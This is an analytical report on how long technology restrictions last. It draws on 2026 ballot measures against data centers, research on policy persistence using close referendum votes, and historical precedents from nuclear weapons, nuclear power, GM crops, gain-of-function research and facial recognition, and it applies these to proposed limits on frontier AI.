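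Many projects are also exempt. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* explains that state law often protects a developer that already has its approvals, even if voters later ban that kind of building. It adds that existing data centers could charge higher rents because they will face less new competition. Higher rents would make computing power more expensive, which might slow AI a little everywhere, but companies that already own large data centers would suffer least.

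A developer might also get around a cap by dividing a large campus into several smaller ones. The measure on the December 15 ballot in Mandan, North Dakota, would count the combined demand of multiple data centers to prevent this (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

### Lawsuits and early repeals

Opponents of the ballot measures have mostly gone to court over whether voters may decide the question. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, residents proposed requiring voter approval for special tax districts worth more than $10 million, which cities use to finance large developments. Business groups sued. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) reported that the judge let the vote proceed but warned that the result could be invalid. Voters approved the measure that spring by 66% to 34%.

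Other petitions never reached the ballot. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, a judge ruled in March that residents of Independence, Missouri, could not hold a referendum on tax breaks for a data center. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions didn't include legal descriptions of the land.

The same page records an early repeal in Mason, Michigan, that could easily be miscounted as a failed restriction. Residents thought the city's data center ordinance was too weak and petitioned for a vote on it, but the council repealed it by 4 to 2 instead of holding the vote. The mayor said that waiting for a referendum would have suspended the ordinance for five months, whereas after a repeal the council could pass a new one at its next meeting.

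By early December, no town appears to have repealed its November ban, but the bans were only a month old. Tietz told WVXU that his industry hopes to work with Ohio communities "to remove those bans". Removing a ban from a city charter will usually require another public vote.

The next big test is in Coweta County, where residents will decide on January 12, 2027, whether to cancel the rezoning for the $17 billion Project Sail and ban all other data centers. The petition for the vote had 11,065 valid signatures, 94 more than it needed. A judge dismissed an objection from one of the developers, whose lawyer expects further litigation.

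## How long enacted policies last: evidence from close votes

The data center bans of November 2026 are too new to show how long they will last. But the economist Zach Freitas-Groff has used more than a century of American votes on contested state policies to measure how long the outcome of a vote matters. His paper, *Persistence in Policy*, began as doctoral research at Stanford. He summarised it under his username in *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (zdgroff, 2023), and a later version adds simulations.

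When Freitas-Groff announced the paper in November 2023, he gave the example of Oregon, which had an income tax, and neighboring Washington, which didn't, seemingly because of choices made nearly a century earlier. Oregon's voters approved the tax in 1930 by 105,189 votes to 95,207, or 52.49%, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure Nos. 316-317, Progressive Income Tax Referendum (1930)*. If about 5,000 yes voters had voted no, the tax would have lost.

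Washington's voters overwhelmingly approved an income tax in 1932, but the state Supreme Court struck it down by 5 to 4, according to Goodman (2012), *How Two State Tax Systems Have (and Haven’t) Shaped Metro Portland*. On the same day, the court upheld a tax on businesses' gross income, describing it as an emergency measure that would be "but temporary". Decades later, the business tax was still one of the state's main taxes, according to KUOW, a Seattle public radio station.

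### Comparing narrow wins with narrow losses

One pair of states can't show whether such long effects are typical. Freitas-Groff therefore took a subset of states and collected the statewide referendums since 1900 that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, which is usually 50%. This gave him more than 800 policies. He traced the legal history of each one to see whether it, or a version of it, was in effect in later decades.

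He left out lopsided results because popularity would distort the comparison. A measure that wins 70% of the vote may well be law 50 years later, but a state with that much support for a policy would probably have adopted it anyway. Measures that get 50.4% and 49.6% are likely to have had similar support and similar opponents, and bad weather or another contest on the same ballot could have decided which of them passed. If so, passing is almost random, and later differences between the narrow winners and the narrow losers are probably due to the vote itself.

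In its simplest form, a regression discontinuity estimates this equation for a given number of years after the vote:

Y = a + b × Pass + c × m + d × Pass × m + e

Y is 1 if the policy is operative and 0 if it isn't. Pass is 1 if the measure passed and 0 if it failed, and m is the share of votes in favor minus the share needed. The terms with c and d let the chance of being operative change with the level of support, at different rates on the two sides of the threshold, and e covers everything else. For a measure that only just fails, m is almost zero and Pass is 0, so the predicted chance is a. For one that only just passes, it is a + b, so b is the effect of passing.

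This works only if nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold. It would also fail if one side could control the result precisely enough to turn narrow losses into narrow wins, which is hard when hundreds of thousands of people vote.

### Why 80% survival means a 40-point effect

A century after the vote, just under 80% of the narrowly passed policies were operative, compared with just under 40% of the narrowly failed ones, which states had adopted later. Rounding these figures gives b = 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. Freitas-Groff estimates an effect of slightly more than 40 percentage points after 20, 40 and 100 years.

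Of every 100 policies that narrowly passed, about 80 are still operative, but about 40 would have been operative even if they had narrowly failed. The vote made the difference for the other 40, so the 80% figure alone overstates its effect. This comparison is not possible in Thrower's study of executive orders, or in any study that follows only enacted measures, because there is no group of failed measures.

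Freitas-Groff calls the 40-point difference "persistence", but the durability of a restriction, as defined earlier, corresponds to the 80%. Either figure can change without the other, so "the effect of passing" is a clearer name for the difference.

Most of the decline in that effect comes early. Many policies that narrowly failed passed within a few years or decades, but few passed after that. Early and later risks can affect a rule very differently. In an invented example, Rule A has a 1% chance of repeal every year, while Rule B has a 3% chance in each of its first five years and a 0.1% chance in each later year.

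| Years after adoption | Chance that rule A survives | Chance that rule B survives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 86% |
| 20 | 82% | 85% |
| 50 | 61% | 82% |
| 100 | 37% | 78% |

B looks like the weaker rule after five years, but after a century it is more than twice as likely as the other to be in place. A few early repeals of AI laws would therefore be poor evidence that the surviving laws will continue to be repealed at the same rate.

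Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of the effect at about 50 years. He also thinks that passing a policy probably keeps it in place for at least 100 years longer on average than it would otherwise have been. The second estimate needs more caution because much of it depends on the second century after the vote, and data that begin in 1900 cover very little of that period. The effect starts at 100 points on the day of the vote and falls to about 40 after a century, so passing adds only roughly 50 years of operation in the first century. Even the 40-point figure can come only from referendums held before the mid-1920s.

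Still, 50 extra years is about ten times what many advocacy groups had expected. According to Freitas-Groff, groups that estimate the value of their campaigns typically assume that a victory brings a policy forward by about five years.

Starting a campaign may have a larger effect than winning a vote that is already on the ballot, because supporters who lose narrowly often try again, which shrinks the gap between winners and losers. Using a method that Stephanie Cellini and colleagues developed to study votes on school funding, Freitas-Groff estimated that a successful campaign raises the chance of the policy later being in place by around 60 percentage points. As a simplified example, suppose a third of narrow losers soon win a second vote, and their policies then last as well as those that passed the first time. The gap between narrow winners and narrow losers would then be only two-thirds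 of the campaign's effect, or 40 points. The method assumes that passing has the same effect on the first attempt as on the tenth, which Freitas-Groff admits is a fairly strong assumption.

### What narrow losers do next

*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) tracked these second attempts directly, using 1,640 referendums on paying to preserve open land, held by 1,031 American municipalities between 1988 and 2012. The study used the same kind of design, except that it measured the effect of failing and modeled the influence of the vote margin as a curve instead of a straight line.

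The researchers also checked whether the comparison was fair. Towns within five points of the threshold on either side had similar incomes, education levels and other characteristics. If campaigners had been able to turn narrow losses into narrow wins, there should have been unusually many narrow wins and few narrow losses, but a statistical test found no sign of this (p = 0.571). A conventional comparison of passed and failed measures gave results that differed from the close-vote results by a factor of about ten.

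In the five years after a close vote, towns where the referendum narrowly failed held 0.47 more referendums on average, and passed 0.28 more, than towns where it narrowly passed. About 0.3 of the extra referendums came within the first year. Gill and colleagues interpret this as nearly half of the losing towns trying again and over a quarter succeeding, but the gaps don't measure those shares, because winning towns also held later referendums.

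Towns that had failed by less than 10 points improved their vote margin by about 11 points on average on their second attempt. Campaigners may have won people over, or the first result may have been unusually bad and the second more normal. Towns that failed also tended to ask for less money the next time, although that pattern weakened when Gill and colleagues looked only at close results.

Towns that failed at first still never caught up with the others, on average, in money for conservation. The data don't show whether a second referendum was about the same piece of land, so some "second attempts" may have been new projects. Because a town rarely sells land it has bought to preserve, the study is much better evidence on whether defeated measures later pass than on whether approved ones are repealed.

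### Why few people return to the question

Freitas-Groff's explanation is that people stop paying attention. His model, based on "time-varying political interest" (Stanford IRISS, *Zach Freitas-Groff*), assumes that changing a policy takes effort. Someone has to collect signatures, find a sponsor or pay for a campaign, and people do this only when they care unusually strongly. A policy therefore tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is near a peak.

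After a peak, interest usually falls back towards its normal level, whichever side won. The people who might have repealed a winning measure have turned to other issues, as have many who might have revived a losing one. A law can then survive for decades after most voters stop wanting it. Downs made a similar point about the last stage of his issue-attention cycle.

The main rival explanation is that policies create their own support. Pensioners defend the pensions they receive, for example, and people can get used to a law they once opposed. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters changed their minds in response to a policy or that policies built support over time. This explanation also doesn't easily explain why measures that narrowly failed tended to stay out of force, much as those that narrowly passed tended to stay in place. A policy that never took effect has no beneficiaries to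 defend it, yet about 60% of the measures that narrowly failed were still not in place a century later.

He also considered whether the policies were too trivial for anyone to revisit. He rated each policy's impact on a five-point scale and separately used official forecasts of its impact on public finances, but neither measure predicted the size of the effect of passing. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger, because states often repeal such laws.

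Legal obstacles don't seem to be the main reason either, since the effect hardly varied with how hard it is to get a measure on a state's ballot. The effect was also similar across topics and for left- and right-leaning policies. Smaller datasets on state laws, acts of Congress and referendums in other countries showed a similar pattern over shorter periods.

Much of this argument relies on ruling out other explanations. But the attention explanation also predicts that a single vote should matter less when people keep following the issue, and that prediction could have failed.

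### When a single vote matters less

Freitas-Groff found that passing had a smaller effect for measures that had received more news coverage before the election season and for measures that directly affected more people. The difference was not large, and most other features of a policy did not predict the size of the effect.

A smaller effect doesn't have to mean more repeals. It can also mean that more of the failed measures pass later, as these invented figures show:

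| Type of issue | Operative after passing | Operative after failing | Effect of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Opponents keep returning | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Supporters keep returning | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

The outcome in the second row would be bad for supporters of a restriction on AI, and the one in the third would be good for them. Frequent AI news could lead to either.

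States may eventually adopt popular policies even if they fail in one vote. In Freitas-Groff's simulation, the effect after 100 years was about a quarter smaller for ballot initiatives with more than 55% support, which would reduce an effect of 40 points to about 30. He also looked at states that require a supermajority, where a measure can fail with majority support. The results were broadly similar. More of the failed measures may have passed in the following decade, but there were too few cases to be sure.

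Failed tax measures and failed bills in Congress more often came back in a weaker form. A legislature can cut a tax rate or a fine until enough opponents accept it, but the question of whether to allow the death penalty leaves less room for compromise. The study counts a policy as operative if a version of it is in effect, so even California's SB 1047, which came back as the much weaker SB 53, might count.

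A state might also reject one policy and later adopt a different one with the same purpose, which a history of the original policy would miss. Freitas-Groff suspects that such substitutes are uncommon because he saw little difference between subjects, even though substitutes should be easier to find for some subjects than for others.

The biggest gap in this evidence, when applied to AI, is technological change. Few of these policies concerned a technology that develops nearly as quickly, and there are too few cases on any one subject to estimate its separate effect. A rule can stay in force but become irrelevant. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year (an invented rate). After five years, a developer could match a model at that threshold with about 3 × 10^24 operations, and the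 law, though still in force, wouldn't cover the new model.

Freitas-Groff thinks technology may limit the practical effect of many policies more than politics does. To allow for this and other complications, he suggests counting 50 to 100 years of benefit instead of 150. Commenting on his summary, Vasco Grilo questioned whether that reduction was enough and suggested measuring what a law was supposed to change, such as the number of hens in cages, as well as whether the law remained in place. For a limit on frontier AI, researchers could count how many models it had delayed or kept off the market.

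### Federal laws after they pass

Research on Congress has found more change than the referendum results might suggest. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, 2008) found that whether Congress later amended a major law depended partly on the political conditions when it passed. Laws enacted under divided government were more likely to be amended. One plausible reason is that both parties had to accept provisions they disliked, so each had something to change when it gained power.

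An amendment can strengthen a law, weaken it or correct a mistake. A law that Congress has amended ten times may be in better condition than a forgotten one, so amendment rates and repeal rates shouldn't be combined into one measure of failure.

*After Enactment* (Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, 2010) tracked federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. Many ended, and others grew or shrank. Their prospects depended heavily on how much the partisan makeup of Congress had changed since they were created. Most programs need money, so Congress has to return to their budgets regularly, even if the public has lost interest, whereas a prohibition continues until somebody repeals it. This difference may explain the apparent conflict with Freitas-Groff's long-lasting policies.

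Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) is about reforms that take something away from organised groups to benefit the general public. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but the groups that wanted tax breaks still existed, and later Congresses gave them new ones. Airline deregulation lasted much better. Congress abolished the agency that controlled fares and routes, and airlines reorganised their business around competition, so going back would have been expensive.

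Patashnik argues that a reform lasts if it changes institutions and gives powerful groups reasons to adapt to it. This is closer to the idea that policies create their own support, which Freitas-Groff's data didn't confirm. Patashnik and Freitas-Groff could both be right about different policies. A policy needs no defenders if all sides lose interest after the vote, but it probably does need them if one side is an industry that pays lobbyists every year. Patashnik's case studies explain how particular reforms survived or unravelled, but a handful of well-known cases can't provide a survival rate.

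### Which limits on AI would last longest?

None of these studies included a limit on frontier AI. The last column of the table is therefore inference from other policies.

| Feature of a restriction | Related finding | Probable result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| It needs no yearly budget | Federal programs are vulnerable when Congress changes | A ban or a duty to report lasts longer than an agency's testing program |
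| It stays in the news | More coverage went with a smaller effect of passing | More attempts to repeal it, and more attempts to revive it if it fails |
| It depends on fines or thresholds that are easy to adjust | Failed taxes and bills often returned in weaker form | Some version survives, but with less force |
| A divided government enacts it | Such laws were more likely to be amended | More revisions, in either direction |
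| Companies invest in complying with it | Reforms lasted when industries reorganised around them | Companies have less to gain from repeal |
| It uses a fixed computing threshold | Few referendums concerned fast-changing technology | It remains in force but covers fewer of the dangerous models |

The fourth row would apply to any AI law that the new Democratic Congress passes and Trump signs. The fifth would help an audit requirement last, because auditors would earn money from it and companies would set up departments to handle the audits. It would do little to help a ban on superintelligence last, because a ban gives companies no reason to reorganise and they could profit enormously from repeal.

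The attention explanation may be too optimistic about how long AI restrictions in general will last, because it works best when supporters and opponents both lose interest. Voters could forget a rule within a year, but a company whose next model depends on it would not, and would have the lawyers and money to keep asking for changes. On the other hand, each new model or incident could renew voters' interest, which doesn't happen with most referendum questions.

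A company's own promise probably doesn't last as long as a law. Freitas-Groff guessed from research on shareholder votes that corporate policies are less persistent than public ones, but he was very unsure.

The local data center bans are closest in form to the measures he studied, although many didn't pass narrowly. In Upper Sandusky, where the ban won easily, the city might have limited data centers at some point even without the November vote. That makes the ban fairly likely to last, but it also means the vote had less effect than it seems.

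Inertia would protect a ban on regulation just as well. If Congress had passed the ten-year freeze on state AI laws in 2025, supporters of regulation would have had to find the votes to repeal it, perhaps at a time when few people were thinking about AI. Defeats can also last, since most of the proposals that narrowly failed in Freitas-Groff's data were never adopted.

Inattention, however, makes a pause with an end date less likely to last. The data center moratoriums in Maine, for example, will lapse if nobody acts. To extend them, supporters would have to win again after interest had faded.

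## What happened to restrictions on earlier technologies

Few of the referendums in Freitas-Groff's study concerned a fast-changing technology. The histories of nuclear weapons, nuclear power, genetically modified crops, dangerous virus experiments and facial recognition can provide some of the missing evidence. People tried to halt or restrict all five, with very different results.

### The nuclear freeze that never became law

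In 1980, the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Relations between the superpowers had broken down and President Ronald Reagan's arms build-up frightened many people, but no single event triggered the campaign that followed. In June 1982, as many as a million people demonstrated in New York.

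That autumn, the campaign won in nine of the ten states that voted on a freeze and in all but three of 37 local votes. *The Freeze Down South* (Roach and Tullos, 1983) counts over 11 million votes in favor. NukeWatch, a campaign group, gives 10.7 million out of some 18 million, or about 60%. The votes could only advise the federal government, because a state can't negotiate with a foreign power. Wisconsin's question, for example, asked whether the state should tell the president and Congress that its people wanted a negotiated moratorium (Ballotpedia, *Wisconsin International Nuclear Weapons Reduction Negotiations Advisory Question (September 1982)*).

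The House of Representatives had nearly endorsed a freeze before any of these states voted. On August 5, 1982, it voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with a milder text, according to Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 590*. The milder text put off a freeze until both countries had sharply cut their forces to equal levels (Congressional Research Service, 1982). If one member had switched sides, the replacement would have failed on a tie.

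The November elections helped the nuclear freeze campaign. CBS found that 55% of the new House members favored the freeze, compared with 49% of the incumbents, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze*. The House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149 on May 4, 1983, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* described the resolution as non-binding, and Reagan's supporters had added a clause that would end any freeze unless arms reductions followed within a set time.

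Reagan still called the resolution "not an answer to arms control that I can responsibly support", as Press' *N-freeze call fails to thaw Reagan* (1983) reported. The Senate set aside a freeze proposal by 58 to 40 that October, and in November the United States began deploying new missiles in West Germany.

The United States and the Soviet Union later signed the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and the START treaty of 1991, which cut their long-range weapons. The INF Treaty was in force for 31 years, until the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it. The treaties went further than a freeze in that they removed existing weapons, but they left both countries free to develop other kinds.

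How much the campaign contributed to these treaties is uncertain. In 1983, Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons, which suggests that public pressure affected him. But in November 1981, a year before most of the state votes, he had already offered to give up the missiles later covered by the INF Treaty. Protests in Western Europe were probably a bigger concern for him then. The Soviet Union also had to agree, and did so only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. Irreplaceable, which calls for an AI freeze, can cite the movement as a precedent for changing a president's tone, but not for winning a freeze.

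### Reactor moratoria that lasted for decades

State limits on nuclear power plants were binding from the start. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* (2026) counts 14 states that adopted them, beginning with Rhode Island in 1974 and California in 1976. Some states banned new plants outright, some required approval from the legislature or the voters, and others allowed no new plants until the federal government had a permanent repository for nuclear waste.

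The lack of a repository for nuclear waste was a main reason for the moratoria on new nuclear plants. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania increased public opposition, but it happened too late to explain the laws in Rhode Island and California.

In June 1976, Californians voted about two to one against Proposition 15, which could have forced existing nuclear reactors to reduce their output or close. Days earlier, the legislature had passed milder laws that blocked new plants until there was an approved way to dispose of their waste. The federal government still hasn't opened a waste repository. The moratorium was almost 50 years old when *States Are Lifting Bans On Nuclear Power* (Kaufman, 2026) listed California among the states considering repeal.

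Utilities challenged the California moratorium, but the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. The court held that only the federal government may regulate radiation safety, but that states may refuse new reactors for economic reasons. A state AI law might also survive federal preemption more easily if it concerns something states traditionally control, depending on the wording of the federal law.

The moratoria also lasted because few companies wanted to build reactors. Construction costs rose, electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades. Hardly anyone had a reason to spend money on repeal until demand for electricity rose and states looked for sources that don't emit carbon.

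The U.S. Department of Energy gives the dates of the first four full repeals in the table.

| State | Restriction adopted | Full repeal | Approximate years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 1983 | 2016 | 33 |
| Kentucky | 1984 | 2017 | 33 |
| Montana | 1978 | 2021 | 43 |
| West Virginia | 1996 | 2022 | 26 |
| Illinois | 1987 | 2026 | 39 |

Illinois lifted its restrictions on new nuclear reactors in stages. Governor JB Pritzker vetoed a repeal in 2023, then agreed later that year to allow reactors of up to 300 megawatts from 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *US States Continue to Generate Nuclear Legislation* (2025). The legislature passed a full repeal in October 2025, and Pritzker signed it in January 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance dates the full repeal to 2025, while Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* dates it to the start of 2026.

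The five moratoria lasted about 35 years on average. This average probably understates how long such laws last, because it leaves out those still in force. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101* lists restrictions in Minnesota, Oregon, Rhode Island and Vermont, for example.

New Jersey ended its nuclear restriction in April 2026 by changing one condition. Its old law required a method of waste disposal that no company could provide, and the new law accepts safe storage that meets federal rules, according to *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (Nuclear News, 2026). That made six repeals among the 14 states. But a study in Hawaii recommended keeping the state's moratorium, Kaufman reported, and a New York state senator was planning to propose a new two-year one.

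### Europe's unofficial moratorium on modified crops

The European Union approved 18 genetically modified (GM) products between October 1991 and October 1998, according to FoodNavigator's *EU* (2005). *The interplay between societal concerns and the regulatory frame on GM crops* (Devos, Reheul and colleagues, 2006) describes how opposition grew as these products reached fields and shops. In 1996, campaigners blockaded shipments of GM soybeans and maize. Consumers boycotted GM food, and major supermarket chains removed it from their own brands.

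An outbreak of mad cow disease had shaken Europeans' confidence in food safety, as Pew Charitable Trusts noted, although the disease had nothing to do with genetic modification and no GM product had caused a disaster. An unrelated failure can therefore increase support for restricting a technology if people blame the same regulators or companies.

In June 1999, Austria, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would accept no new GM crops until the EU revised its rules. They could block new approvals without passing a law because approvals depended on the cooperation of the member states and the European Commission. Some governments also banned products that the EU had already approved.

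The EU later denied before the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the moratorium on GM approvals had existed. After complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina, a WTO (2006) panel found that it had existed from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delays for 24 of 27 products. August 2003 was when the WTO set up the panel, but the EU did not resume approvals until May 2004, when it allowed a variety of GM maize as food, so the moratorium lasted almost five years. During that time, five GM rapeseed and cotton events (inserted gene combinations) still received clearance for processed foods such as oil.

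During those five years, the EU wrote stricter rules that required companies to monitor GM crops after release, make them traceable through the supply chain, and label more products. The number of field trials fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001, and many companies moved their research elsewhere.

The US Trade Representative argued in *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2006) that the EU's GM moratorium hadn't really ended, because many products were still stuck in the approval process. The EU replied that it had decided on ten applications since 2003, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*. Both accounts can be true if the EU was deciding applications very slowly. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban GM cultivation on their own territory, and 17 did so that year. European farmers grow only one GM crop, a type of maize, although Europe imports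 a lot of GM soy for animal feed.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026) loosened some of these rules in June 2026. According to EUbusiness' *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* (2026), plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced will be exempt from most GM rules, unless they tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides. More heavily modified plants will still need a risk assessment and approval. Inf'OGM, a critic of the change, objects that the exempt plants need neither and that member states can't ban their cultivation. The exemption will take effect two years after the law enters into force, according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*.

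### Three years without federal money for risky virus research

In 2011, two research teams announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. This was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In response to the controversy, leading flu researchers voluntarily agreed in January 2012 to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

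In 2014, US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. These accidents led the White House to pause federal funding that October for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The demand for a pause came mostly from other scientists, not from a mass movement.

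The pause applied only to federally funded research, though the White House asked privately funded researchers to join it voluntarily. The New York Times reported in December 2017 that the pause initially stopped 21 projects, but that the government later exempted ten of them. The National Institutes of Health lifted the pause that month, after three years and two months, because the government had created a process for reviewing risky proposals. A conditional pause should end when its condition is met, as this one did, though the new process reviewed only a few projects in the following years.

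The dispute returned after some scientists and politicians argued that Covid-19 had come from a laboratory. In 2023, Florida banned research that makes potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous. In May 2025, President Trump again paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and asked for a new policy within 120 days, but officials missed the deadline. A researcher who stopped tracking the restriction in 2024 would have concluded that it had ended permanently.

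### How cities loosened bans on facial recognition

In May 2019, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 to ban the police and other city agencies from using facial recognition. Researchers had found that commercial face-analysis systems made more mistakes with women and darker-skinned people, and civil liberties groups feared constant surveillance. About 20 other local governments passed their own limits, several during the protests after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020.

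Some of the limits soon weakened:

| Place | Restriction | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| California | Ban on facial recognition in police body cameras, from January 2020 | Expired after three years |
| Virginia | Local police need the legislature's permission, from July 2021 | A new law allowed many uses a year later |
| Vermont | Police ban, October 2020 | Exception for child sexual exploitation cases, 2021 |
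| New Orleans | City ban, December 2020 | Council allowed searches for violent crimes, July 2022 |

New Orleans changed its rule during a sharp rise in murders. A restriction may be especially vulnerable if its opponents can point to crimes that the technology might help solve, and if they work for the same government that passed it. California's ban ended because legislators didn't renew it. A bill to make it permanent failed in 2022, which fits the idea that inertia makes a pause with an end date less likely to last.

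Police could also get around a ban that was still in force. In 2024, The Washington Post reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked other police forces to run facial recognition searches for them. A year later, it reported that a private camera network had been sending New Orleans police live alerts when it recognised wanted people, although the city's looser 2022 rule allowed only limited searches.

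The five histories compare as follows:

| Restriction | Trigger | Who demanded it | Legal form | Years in force | How it ended or why it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze | Superpower tension and the arms build-up | Mass movement | Advisory votes and a House resolution | None | The Senate and Reagan opposed it |
| New US reactors | Nuclear waste, costs and safety fears | Local campaigners, voters and legislators | State laws | About 26 to 43 for the five in the table, longer elsewhere | No waste repository, and few companies wanted to build |
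| GM crops in Europe | GM food in shops, after unrelated food scares | Consumers, campaigners and some governments | Governments withheld approval | Almost 5, followed by stricter rules | New rules replaced it |
| Gain-of-function funding | Flu experiments and laboratory accidents | Mostly scientists | Executive funding pause | About 3 | A review process replaced it, but a pause returned in 2025 |
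| Police facial recognition | Evidence of errors and fear of surveillance | Civil liberties groups and protesters | City and state laws | From 1 to more than 5 | Some expired or gained exceptions |

### One author's estimates of what protest achieved

In 2023, Charlie Harrison reviewed historical protests to judge whether protests against AI might work. The review included the nuclear freeze and the European crop moratorium. For each case, Harrison estimated how many percentage points protests had added to the chance of the outcome:

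| Outcome | Estimated effect of protests |
|---|---|
| UK adopted specific emissions cuts in 2019 | 40 to 70 points |
| Harvard's geoengineering experiment stopped | 30 to 60 points |
| Europe's moratorium on GM crops | 30 to 50 points |
| Reagan's move towards arms control | 20 to 40 points |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10 to 30 points |
| Nuclear arms treaties after the freeze campaign | 5 to 15 points |

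The ranges Harrison called confidence intervals are one author's judgment, not the result of a statistical model. Harrison spent only a few hours on each case, admitted that important facts might be missing, and disclosed having taken part in AI protests. At least one date is wrong. The review gives February 2022, a year too late, as the date of the letter that helped stop Harvard's planned test of reflective particles in the upper atmosphere.

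In the first version, Harrison also defined the effect of protests incorrectly, as 100% minus the chance that the restriction would have happened without them. A commenter pointed out that a restriction isn't certain to follow protests just because it did happen. If the chance of a restriction was 20% without protests and 60% with them, protests added 40 percentage points, but Harrison's formula would give 80.

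Harrison changed the definition to the difference between the two probabilities. The review doesn't show how Harrison estimated either probability, so a reader can't check whether the published ranges fit the new definition. The ranking of the estimates is still plausible. Harrison thinks the freeze campaign affected Reagan's approach much more than the treaties, which also needed Soviet agreement. A campaign for a binding limit on AI would face the same problem if the limit required China's agreement.

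*Go Mobilize*, Harrison's longer study of the European crop protests, treats them as a useful comparison for AI because the protesters also faced powerful companies. Another commenter on the shorter review thought AI companies would have far more to spend on lobbying than companies had in any of the historical cases. Harrison disagreed, noting that American biotechnology companies had spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. The commenter's objection looks stronger now, because the super PAC Leading the Future raised almost as much in 2025 alone.

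### How similar these technologies are to AI

None of the five technologies resembles frontier AI in every important way.

| Technology | Commercial value | Military rivalry | Who had to comply | Ease of verification | Harm visible beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Limited to contractors | Intense | Two governments | Moderate for missiles, harder for warheads | Yes, in Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
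| New US reactors | High in theory, but costs were rising | Little | A few dozen utilities | Easy | Partly |
| GM crops in Europe | High for seed companies | None | Seed companies, farmers and importers | Fairly easy with laboratory tests | No proven harm to consumers |
| Gain-of-function research | Low | Some, through biodefense | A small number of laboratories | Easy for grants, hard for private work | Accidents, but no pandemic known to come from this work |
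| Police facial recognition | Modest | Little | Police in each city or state | Hard | Errors, with most known wrongful arrests later |
| Frontier AI | Very high | Intense | A few companies in several countries | Easier for large data centers than for what runs inside them | Break-ins in 2026, but no mass casualties |

Among earlier technologies, nuclear weapons most resemble AI in the military rivalry surrounding them. The public demanded a freeze and didn't get one, but officials eventually negotiated limits they could check. Satellites could count missile silos, and the INF Treaty let inspectors visit missile sites. Satellite images can also reveal a large data center, but they can't show whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

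GM crops are a better match for the commercial side of AI, because large companies had invested in products they wanted to sell. But European shoppers could easily buy ordinary maize instead, often without noticing a difference in price or taste, while people who use AI every day would lose more if a restriction took it away. A restriction on only future models would let them keep the ones they had, which would make it more like the crop moratorium.

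AI is easier to restrict than facial recognition because only a few companies build frontier models, while thousands of police departments might use a facial recognition system. But the San Francisco police didn't need to own the software if another department would run a search for them, and once an AI model is available, a company could evade a local limit in the same way.

The crop moratorium shows that people don't always wait for proven harm before they demand a restriction. However, another of Harrison's commenters pointed out that nuclear weapons, fossil fuels and GM crops were all in use before people tried to stop them, whereas the first use of a sufficiently dangerous AI might leave no time to react. Harrison agreed that geoengineering was a closer parallel to AI here, because opponents stopped the Harvard experiment before it began. But a university gives up much less by stopping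 a small experiment than an AI company would by stopping its work.

A forecast of how long an AI restriction will last can depend largely on which earlier restriction it is based on. A forecaster might expect an AI restriction to last 30 years by comparing it to the reactor moratoria, or one year by comparing it to Virginia's limit on facial recognition. To justify either estimate, the forecaster would have to show that the AI restriction resembles the earlier one in the ways that affect how long restrictions last.

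### What the longest restrictions had in common

The reactor moratoria and the European crop rules are the clearest examples of restrictions that lasted. Both required companies to get permission before they could start, so the restrictions stayed in place unless officials acted. California's body-camera ban, by contrast, lapsed when legislators did nothing. The licensing system in the Sanders and Casar bill would also restrict companies by default, at least until a friendlier official began to approve every application.

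How long a restriction lasted also depended on who could meet the conditions for ending it. California's reactor law required a waste repository, which no utility could provide by itself. The government could end the gain-of-function pause by creating a new review process, and did so within about three years. The Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition on superintelligence could last, like California's law, because no company could meet its conditions alone.

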